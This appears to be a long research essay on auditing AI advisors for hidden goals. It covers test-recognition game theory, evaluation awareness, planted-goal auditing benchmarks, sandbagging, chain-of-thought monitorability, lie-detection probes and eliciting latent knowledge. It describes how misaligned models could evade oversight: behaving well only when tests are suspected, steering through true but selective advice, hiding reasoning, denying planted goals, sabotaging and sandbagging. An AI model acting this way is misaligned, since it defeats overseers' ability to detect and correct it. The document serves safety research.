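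A misaligned AI that can detect when it is being tested behaves well until deployment and badly afterwards. It therefore passes tests as often as an aligned AI, so a pass is no evidence of whether an AI is aligned.

Now suppose the developer runs a fresh copy of the AI in each test, with the same memory every time and a task that looks just like the real one. No copy can tell whether it is in the first test, the last test or the real task. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Since every copy is in the same position, the AI can only choose one probability *p* of playing the good action, and that probability applies everywhere. If the developer deploys only an AI that behaves well in all *N* tests, a misaligned AI expects to gain

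p^N × [R − (R + 1)p]

The first factor is its chance of passing and the second is what deployment is then worth to it. If it always plays the bad action, it never passes. If it always plays the good one, it passes and then gets an outcome it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between:

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With one test and *R* = 1, that is a quarter, so three in four misaligned AIs give themselves away. Putting the formula back into p^N gives the share that passes every test:

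| Tests | R = 1 | R = 9 | R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% | 35% |
| 100 | almost none | 0.001% | 14% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost none | 0.002% |

An AI with a high *R* is fairly willing to behave well now and then for a later chance to misbehave. Catching such AIs takes many more tests, but enough tests catch nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. Testing also has a disciplining effect, because a misaligned AI that gets through the tests can't tell that it has. With *R* = 9 and ten tests, it keeps choosing the good action 82% of the time.

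A milder steering advisor might prefer giving honest advice to giving none, for example because it hopes to steer later. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can then get good behaviour from it all the time. By their formula, if a steered recommendation is worth ten times as much to the advisor as an honest one, nine tests are enough to make steering not worth the risk. The advisor would then stay honest only as long as it was unsure whether it was being tested. It would pass every test, so the checker would never learn that it had a hidden goal.

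The developer could instead let the AI remember its tests and choose their number at random. In theory, this works if the developer can commit to deploying the AI after that number of tests. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a commitment the tests are useless. The AI knows that after the longest possible run of tests the next task must be real, so it misbehaves then. A developer who foresees this has learned nothing from the earlier tests.

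So the good results depend on the AI being unable to tell whether it is in a test or in real use. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that the testing that institutions now do in simulated environments depends on the same assumption. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar game and warns that such models are basic illustrations, not accurate descriptions.

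Chen and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the AI see clues about where it is. They prove that enough tests still catch nearly every misaligned AI, provided that every clue it might see also appears in tests at some minimum rate. That rate matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that real tasks always carry a certain clue, but only 1% of tests do. The AI can behave perfectly when the clue is missing and gamble only when it is present. With *R* = 9, a thousand such tests let through about 14% of misaligned AIs, roughly as many as ten tests that the AIs couldn't recognise. If the clue never appears in tests, running more of them doesn't help.

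The model also assumes that the developer can tell the good action from the bad one during a test. Chen and colleagues call this assumption potentially critical. They consider mathematical proofs an easy case because people can check them, but doubt that the assumption holds for valuable work that involves long-term planning. It fails completely for near-tied job offers, where the checker can't say which letter was the bad action, so an advisor would pass these tests even if it could never recognise a test.

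### How well current models recognise tests

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a test that somebody might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention. People mostly treated this as a curiosity. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model said it suspected a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

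A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate at which models mention being tested is a lower limit on how often they recognise tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of them.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the person in the conversation had a genuine need for the answer. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest one scored highest, and Anthropic's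 rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Companies have since released stronger models, which are probably at least as good at this.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model with a hidden goal would have a reason to hide its ability to recognise tests. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which probably differ from the everyday conversations of any company's advisor.

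An advisor that scores 0.89 would still make many mistakes, but it could limit its risk by steering only in cases that are almost certainly real. Suppose a model's impressions of tests and of real cases follow two bell curves of equal width. A model that scores 0.89 could then identify about 9% of real cases while mistaking only one test in a thousand for a real case. If it steered only in the cases it identified as real, it would have a 90% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row. At a score of 0.76, the share of real cases it could identify falls to about 2%. The actual curves surely have some other shape, so these numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates, but they show that an average score is a poor measure of how well a model can identify the cases where a careful advisor would act.

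Some models already consider how their behaviour would look in a test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, print a transcript from a model they had trained to sabotage its developer, Anthropic. In an invented emergency, someone orders the model to release another model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it considers that obeying could do damage, but that refusing would look good if this were a test and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It looks for evidence of the claimed authority, finds none and refuses. A checker who read only the reply would have judged this behaviour exemplary.

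Evaluation awareness also makes failures harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has noticed that nothing is at stake.

One remedy is to build the tests from real cases. A checker can take conversations that people have had with the advisor, cut each one off just before the recommendation, and have a fresh copy of the advisor write it. Everything up to that point is genuine, but the checker has less control over the test. Red-teaming requires cases where the hidden goal conflicts with the user's interest, so she has to search the records for such cases, or edit a conversation and risk leaving signs of the change. If the advisor asks a question before making its recommendation, someone has to invent the user's reply.

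### Four teams and one planted goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers planted a hidden goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other teams tried to find it.

The goal concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes for reward models to make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught the model that these mistakes were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It exploited the other five without being trained to, which is the main evidence that it had a goal rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit why it did these things.

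The auditing teams knew only that something was wrong with the model. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its cause and everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams succeeded, and the fastest needed one researcher and 90 minutes.

The three successful teams could search a sample of the training data, and all won by finding the few documents that described the reward models' mistakes. The fourth team could only send the model messages, without access to its training data or internals. The model had plenty of odd behaviours to notice, but it was hard to work out what they had in common. Asked about chocolate in a sushi recipe, such a model might say that it adds depth of flavour, and that reply gives no clue to the other 51 behaviours.

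The fastest team found the documents with a white-box tool that lists concepts active inside the model. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same phrase, worked equally well. In this exercise, access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real problem may not be fully explained by a small set of documents.

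Like the fourth team, most people who might want to check an advisor, such as users, journalists and consumer groups, can do little more than send it messages. A steering advisor would also give them fewer clues, since its letters contain nothing as strange as chocolate in sushi.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI system as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, several of them close to covert steering. One model leans subtly toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, another expresses doubts about AI regulation when specific laws come up, and a third encourages users to become emotionally attached to it. Other behaviours, such as becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, have little to do with steering.

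Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. In each pair, one model then had weaker training against confessing and the other had stronger training. In a March 2026 post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of prompts before the training against confessing and about 2% after the stronger version.

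The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words, it had to make ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched. It audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| What the investigator had | Audits with a correct guess |
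|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and starting the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box and take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. With the first, text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text. With the second, it writes what the user would say next. With the third, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply. The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results together.

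The results depended heavily on training, which averages over all 56 models hide. For models trained on documents, text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. For models trained on conversations, the gains from the tools were modest and mostly disappeared with the stronger training. Conversation-trained models given the stronger training were the hardest group to audit. The average success rate across tools for that group was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

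Text completion revealed so much about document-trained models because they had learned their behaviour from text, and continuing a text brought it back. Having a model write the user's side of a chat also worked by recovering traces of the training material. One model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigator had the model write the user's side, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the other, both with the weaker training.

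White-box tools did worse. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five that Sheshadri and colleagues tried raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points compared with ordinary chat alone. One of them, which pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. There were exceptions, such as one version of the model that doubts AI regulation, on which ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 audits and the best white-box tool in 14, though two black-box tools succeeded in 15.

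### Evidence that auditors overlook

An auditor can miss the right answer even when a tool produces the right evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the auditor never used the tool, as in two thirds of the audits where it had text completion without a helper. With this version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the helper version reliably brought out.

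Tools could also mislead the investigator. The honesty tool led some models to admit to faults they didn't have. Petri, an automated auditor that turns short scenarios into long conversations, gave the investigator 50 summaries to read, and it then questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise would have. In half of these audits, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it had only ordinary chat. With Petri, the investigator scored 30.9% overall, slightly worse than without it. But on the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, it got 41 of 64 audits right with Petri, compared with 17 without it.

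In other audits, the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of the peppy model described its rising enthusiasm, which the investigator attributed to sycophancy. For a model that cheats on programming problems, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheat. Checking a guess was easier than thinking of it, as with the list of candidate goals in a statistical test.

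Treutlein and colleagues ran an audit modelled on the ones Anthropic does before releasing a model. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three that sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones, and used Petri to produce about 2,100 conversations. Given two hours with the results, a human researcher identified all five variants correctly. The automated agent on its own flagged only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other, milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring conversations one at a time.

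Reading the worst letter would not have worked on covert steering, because no single letter would stand out as the worst. The saboteurs, by contrast, deleted data and sometimes stated their aim. Treutlein and colleagues say auditors might have to study averages across many tasks to detect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. The researchers say they haven't seen their automated agents do this effectively.

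### What an audit of an honest model would show

Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates are not detection rates, because every model in the benchmark had something to hide and the investigator always made ten guesses. It would have made ten guesses about an honest model too, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor who offers ten candidate goals without knowing which is right also hasn't yet made a specific accusation against the advisor.

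Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models alongside three saboteurs. The human auditor gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, and each real saboteur more than 97%. This is encouraging, but a sample of five leaves the auditor's accuracy very uncertain. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty, and clearing two benign models is even weaker evidence that false alarms are rare.

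*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had less success. Its auditors had to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed on tests from models that did their best. Black-box methods caught most of the simplest cases. In a harder round, they missed sandbagging models and produced many false alarms, while white-box methods did better but were still vulnerable. Further training on the same kind of task exposed every sandbagger through a jump in its performance. A checker can use this method on advice only where she has good answers to train the advisor on. Even then, it would show that the advisor could have given better advice, but not what its goal was.

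### From planted goals to a much smarter advisor

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model, and they expect behaviours that emerge more diffusely to be harder to audit. Their best tools worked largely by recovering the training material. If an advisor came to favour firm C through millions of small rewards for other things, there would be no training documents about firm C for these tools to recover.

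The planted models had been trained not to confess their behaviour, but they had not been trained to suspend it when an auditor was present, so ordinary chat was enough to reveal many of the behaviours. An advisor that steers only in cases it is sure are real would pass audits that these models failed. Ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour in 64.5% of audits, and the miss rate for such an advisor would probably be at least that high.

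The planted models may have been harder to detect in one respect than a model whose goal arose by accident. Researchers trained them not to confess, and before that training many of them confessed readily. A model with an accidental goal might not have been trained this way, and one of today's abilities might admit to the goal if asked. A much smarter advisor could work out for itself that confessing is a bad idea, so asking helps mainly with the systems that come before it.

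Auditors have advantages that will grow. The investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model, and better ones will presumably use their tools better. Auditors can also repeat an audit many times on a model that keeps no memory of earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the reward-model exercise in 13% of attempts. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. If copies failed independently, at least one of ten would find the correct answer 75% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or that combining their findings sometimes lost the right answer. Individual agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and running more copies won't help much if they all fixate on the same one.

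In Chen and colleagues' model, repeated testing helps the auditor because a misaligned AI is caught if it fails even one test. But this holds only while the advisor is unsure whether it is being tested. If it recognises a test case, it will give the same good answer every time the auditor reruns it.

The developer's own auditors can also test copies of the model saved during training, which developers often keep, by putting the same cases to each one. The early copies are less able to recognise a test. In the run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported, evaluation awareness began at 2%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, awareness that the model put into words began at 20%. If an early copy recommends firm C too often in staged cases and later copies stop doing so just as they become good at spotting tests, the auditor should suspect that the advisor learned to hide its preference rather than lost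 it. This only works if the preference appears before the ability to hide it. If an advisor acquires both at about the same time, or forms a goal only once it understands its situation well, no saved copy will show the goal in a test.

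## Looking for a hidden goal inside the advisor

Reading an advisor's internals could avoid two problems with staged tests. A checker can record the internals while the advisor writes to a real engineer, so the checker doesn't have to invent a case that the advisor might recognise as a test. The internals might also reveal what the letter leaves out. The letter recommends firm C for its commute, stable team and pension. If the advisor picked those facts because it predicted they would lead the engineer to choose C, the computation that produced the letter probably included that prediction, even though every sentence in the letter is true.

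A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can record the activations, but they are unlabeled, so a checker needs a way to interpret them.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this chain of thought is in ordinary language, it is the easiest place to start looking, and it can reveal a lot. The saboteur that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote in its chain of thought that refusing an order would look good if the order were a test. An advisor that reasoned its way to firm C might likewise write down its reason for steering the engineer there.

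Reading an advisor's chain of thought can reveal a hidden goal only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's definition of monitorability as how much incriminating information about its own misbehaviour a model puts in its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease substantial and reports it at most output lengths.

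Astra is also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Forkast gives it a score of 60.9% for this, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents the change as an improvement. But it makes Astra harder to check, because reasoning that a model can control is weaker evidence of how it reached a decision.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about long, complicated sabotage, but not about advice. Favoring one of three almost equally good jobs takes hardly any reasoning, so an advisor could do it without writing its reasoning down.

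Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers. This design runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes a word. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

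### Probes and other lie detectors

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, researchers need replies they know are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes them from tests that instruct a model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and ask it whether simple statements are true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The researchers average the activations at a chosen depth over the whole reply, compress the result to 256 numbers, and train the probe to separate lies from honest replies. The probe then scores each new reply.

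Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC, the score Li and colleagues used for recognising tests. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing again gives 0.5.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared probes with simpler methods at Anthropic. They used five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for something harmful. In another, a model follows encrypted instructions and denies having any. They also questioned the chocolate-recommending model from Anthropic's auditing exercise about its goals. They used no labelled examples from the settings, because someone looking for a real hidden goal wouldn't have any.

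Showing a model its own statements and asking whether they were false gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Some general honesty training beforehand raised this to 0.88. In three of the settings, the researchers could also give the judging model the written reasoning behind each statement, which added only 0.01 to 0.04.

Probes did worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had reported an AUROC of 0.964 for a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With a very similar setup on Claude Haiku 3.5, Wang and colleagues got 0.696, or 0.816 when they used only the last token of each reply and searched for the best settings. Their probes also did poorly on the model with the planted goal. A probe's score on one model seems to be a poor guide to how the same method will do on another, though this doesn't mean the original result was wrong.

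The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trained probes on about 153,000 examples and tested them on nine models. With false alarms held to 1%, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after a sabotage attempt began than a separate monitoring model flagged or the agent itself reported. On Kimi K3, one of the larger models, the two best designs reached an AUROC of 0.98 at recognising sabotage, and an ensemble of linear probes reached 0.89. The study also used probes to classify politically motivated falsehoods from models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive topics.

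Lie detectors do much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and trained models from Google's Gemma family to judge whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without the training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked a simple question, with no such training. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 checked them.

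A high AUROC can sound better than it is. If the scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, and the checker accepts false alarms in 1% of honest cases, the detectors would catch roughly these shares of lies (in the last row, of sabotage):

| Detector | AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, unfamiliar lies | 0.70–0.75 | 6–8% |
| Model asked about its own statements | 0.82 | 15% |
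| The same, after honesty training | 0.88 | 25% |
| Trained detector, familiar lies | 0.95 | 50% |
| Best probes, sabotage by Kimi K3 | 0.98 | 72% |

Some of these scores are averages over very different settings, so the last column is only a rough guide.

### True statements with a hidden purpose

All of these detectors were trained on falsehoods or asked to find them, and the letter about firm C contains none. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement the model believes is false. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a lie detector only scores assertions, and that a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. Their instructions to the judging model list omission and technically true but misleading information as kinds of lie. But the settings they describe involve false answers, false denials or false explanations, and none tests one-sided advice made up of true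 statements.

In *Telling FIBS*, probes trained on falsehoods also flagged sabotage, which is an action rather than a statement. This gives some reason for hope, because the probes may respond to something broader than falsehood, such as working against the user. However, an agent that sabotages its task will often have to misreport what it is doing, whereas an advisor that chooses among true statements doesn't.

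One of Hopkins and colleagues' settings comes closer to steering. They showed a model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. When the model followed the star, it justified its choice with reasons drawn from the question and never mentioned the star. The engineer's letter has the same structure, with a recommendation made for one reason and defended with others. Even detectors trained on examples of this kind missed some of them.

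A checker could also ask the advisor whether it picked those facts to get the engineer to firm C. If it did and denies it, the denial is a lie that a detector can score. Wang and colleagues did something like this with the planted goal. Their probes didn't work well on the model's denials, but some of their attempts to make it answer honestly did. It answered honestly about 10% of the time with prompting and 36% with honesty training. In one answer, it listed recommending chocolate in recipes whether or not it was appropriate. Asking four times with the best honesty prompt was about as useful as the training.

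One true confession among many denials would be valuable, because the checker could follow it up with staged cases. But models also confess to things they haven't done. In another of Wang and colleagues' settings, a model admitted its mistake in 77% of the maths problems it got wrong, but also confessed to a mistake in 40% of those it got right. If confessions of steering were equally unreliable, one confession would raise the probability of steering from 10% to only about 18%.

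If someone did build a detector for steering, it wouldn't have to be very accurate on single letters. Suppose it reached 0.75, and the checker knew the average score of an honest advisor's letters. She would need about seven letters to catch an advisor that steered in all of them, and about 68,000 to catch one that steered in one letter out of a hundred. But she would have to get that average from an advisor she already knew to be honest.

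### Concepts, words and answers

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without needing examples of lies, to express each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers look at which texts activate an entry and label it with a concept, such as a place or an emotion. A checker puts in the advisor's activations from writing a letter and gets back a short list of labelled concepts.

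Wang and colleagues found a dictionary entry for "correct multiple-choice answer" in Claude Haiku 3.5. In the setting with harmful questions, it separated true answers from false ones perfectly, which no other method did. It worked because every lie there was a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and because somebody had found the right entry. To catch steering, a checker would need an entry for something like "chosen to influence the reader", which the dictionary may not have. These tools also aren't reliably better than simpler ones. *Avoiding AI deception* reports that lie detectors built on sparse autoencoders generally did worse than detectors built on the raw activations.

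Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate activations into words the model might be about to say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

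where *h* stands for the activations, *t* is a position in the text, and *t′* is the same position or a later one. The average runs over a thousand prompts, so J captures what the activations generally dispose the model to say, whatever the conversation. To read a new set of activations, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The words with the highest scores form a list.

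These lists contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. When models deliberated in tests of their behaviour, the lists included "leverage" and "manipulation". The lists for a model with a planted goal of exploiting reward models included "reward" and "bias", and those for a model disposed to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". The lens therefore detected signs of trained-in aims that the models had not stated.

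For an auditor, the most useful words may be "fake" and "fictional", which sometimes appeared when a model recognised a test. When the researchers removed those representations, some models showed malicious tendencies they had concealed. An auditor could use the lens to identify tests where the advisor seemed to suspect it was being tested, and give less weight to those passes.

Steering would be harder to detect from such a list. If "C" and "accept" appear while the advisor is still reading the engineer's question, it may be planning to get her to C, or it may have concluded that C is best for her. An honest advisor also thinks about what the engineer will do. The list shows which concepts the advisor is using but not how they are related, and we would need to know that to tell whether it is aiming at an effect or only foreseeing it.

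The lens also misses most of what the model represents. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A much smarter advisor may rely on concepts that people have no word for, which the lens would miss.

Activation oracles produce whole sentences, so they could in principle describe such relations. They are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the standard training combines question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and exercises in predicting the text that came before or after the activations. The paper finds problems with the conversations and the prediction exercises, and proposes improving the data and feeding in activations from several layers and tokens at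 once. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles match or exceed the best other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

A checker with an oracle can ask it what outcome the advisor chose this letter to produce, which is what she most wants to know. The oracle will answer fluently, but it was trained on questions whose answers people already knew, and they don't know the answer to this one.

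### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) covers whether training an AI on questions that people can check leads it to answer honestly the questions they can't. The example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then carries out whichever plan it predicts will produce a picture that people like. Most plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

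The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in order to predict that a tampered camera will show a diamond. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

There are at least two ways for a reporter to get all of those cases right. The direct translator puts the information inside the predictor into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In the training cases people are right, so the two reporters give identical answers. They differ only when a plan fools people, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't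 help tell them apart, and if people mislabel some cases, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues tried to construct cases that tell the two kinds of reporter apart. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. It would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics first, but training may give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any science can explain it. People could instead adopt the predictor's own picture of the world, but it may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

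Another approach is to make training prefer the direct translator even when both fit the data. Christiano and colleagues considered several such preferences:

| Preference in training | Why it should favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler reporters | The simulator needs a whole model of a person | With a large enough predictor, translation becomes more complicated than a person |
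| Faster reporters | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating people may be quick on the training questions |
| Reporters that don't wait for the predicted video | The simulator needs to see what people will see | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Reporters that work with only one predictor | The simulator works with almost any | A simulator could check which predictor it has and fail on purpose with others |
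| Reporters whose answers agree across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A simulator could learn to look consistent |

Christiano and colleagues thought that speed and consistency left some room for progress. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Their method rejects a proposal if there is one plausible counterexample, so these failures shouldn't be read as predictions of what training will produce. Ordinary training may usually produce something close to a direct translator. Qwen3-235B's high score when simply asked about lies fits that view. But researchers could check those answers, so both kinds of reporter would have done well.

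### What the letter was chosen to produce

The same ambiguity affects a reporter, or an activation oracle, that has to say why an advisor wrote a letter. Suppose people trained it on letters whose purpose they could recognise:

| Letter | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crude sales pitch for firm C | To get her to C | To get her to C |
| Honest comparison of three offers | To inform her | To inform her |
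| True letter, written to get her to C | To get her to C | To inform her |

Only the last row separates the two, and it is missing from the training data because people would label that letter as honest.

Planted goals can supply some of the missing rows. Researchers who train a model to favour firm C know why it recommends C, even if no reader could tell from the letter. This repeats the vault operator's trick and has the same weakness. A reporter could learn to answer like a well-informed researcher who considers every kind of goal that people think of planting. It would do well on all the planted goals but report nothing unusual about an advisor whose goal nobody had imagined.

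The question about purpose is also harder than the one about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain facts about the world and avoid asking what an AI is trying to do. They acknowledge that their version of the problem doesn't cover subtle manipulation, because a reporter that solved it could still describe a clever plan as chance if the plan worked for reasons people don't understand. In their example, someone who wants more paperclips shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your time to making paperclips, though nothing that happened in between looks wrong to you.

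Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing that advertisement, which made you care about paperclips, with all the others you might have seen. You would have had no preference among them beforehand, and almost none of the others would have made you care about paperclips. The unusual result shows that something selected the advertisement, even if nobody can explain how it worked. For the engineer, the checker would ask which job she would take after each of a thousand equally informative letters. If only three of them lead her to C, and the advisor keeps sending letters like those three to engineers like her, she can detect the steering without knowing the advisor's motive. This requires truthful answers about what she would have done after the other letters, and Christiano and colleagues warn that getting such answers may be a separate unsolved problem.

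A reporter that was truthful only about plain facts would still prevent much of the harm. If the advisor expects firm C to close the engineer's team within two years, the engineer could ask the reporter whether the team will survive, hear that it probably won't, and choose another firm. The advisor could then steer only where the facts leave the options nearly tied and each engineer has little to lose.

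### Steering without a plan

An advisor that plans its steering has to predict how the engineer will react and use that prediction to choose which letter to write. That information must be somewhere in the activations, even if nobody can read it. But an advisor can give biased advice without any such prediction. Suppose a developer trains it on ratings that rise slightly whenever users join a client firm. Over millions of letters, it learns to describe large firms' pensions warmly. It isn't aiming at anything when it writes to the engineer, because training already selected for those warm descriptions.

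This advisor would not count as intending to send the engineer to C under Ward and colleagues' test for intent, because it would write the same letter even if the engineer were certain to join C anyway. It isn't steering under the definition used here. A checker who searched it for a hidden goal would correctly find none, but the engineers would still go to C.

Habits of this kind may be common in models that researchers have trained to lie. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many existing test models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier lie-detection results, good or bad, hard to interpret. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, but it might instead have come to believe it is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of trained models and, in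 most of them, found only limited evidence of the supposedly hidden beliefs. Probes may therefore have failed on Anthropic's planted goal because there was little to find. To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues built 13 models and verified their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning.

Hopkins and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the model that followed the star. The part of the network that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the other part chose the answer. The model would then be making up a plausible reason rather than concealing the real one, and training couldn't teach it to report a cause it can't access.

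Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence about which kinds of steering their lens would reveal. When they suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. A fixed preference for large firms could probably still operate with that part suppressed, so the lens might miss it. Working out which true facts will persuade one particular engineer, and whether she is likely to become suspicious, looks more like the complex reasoning that suffered, so the lens may be more likely to reveal it.

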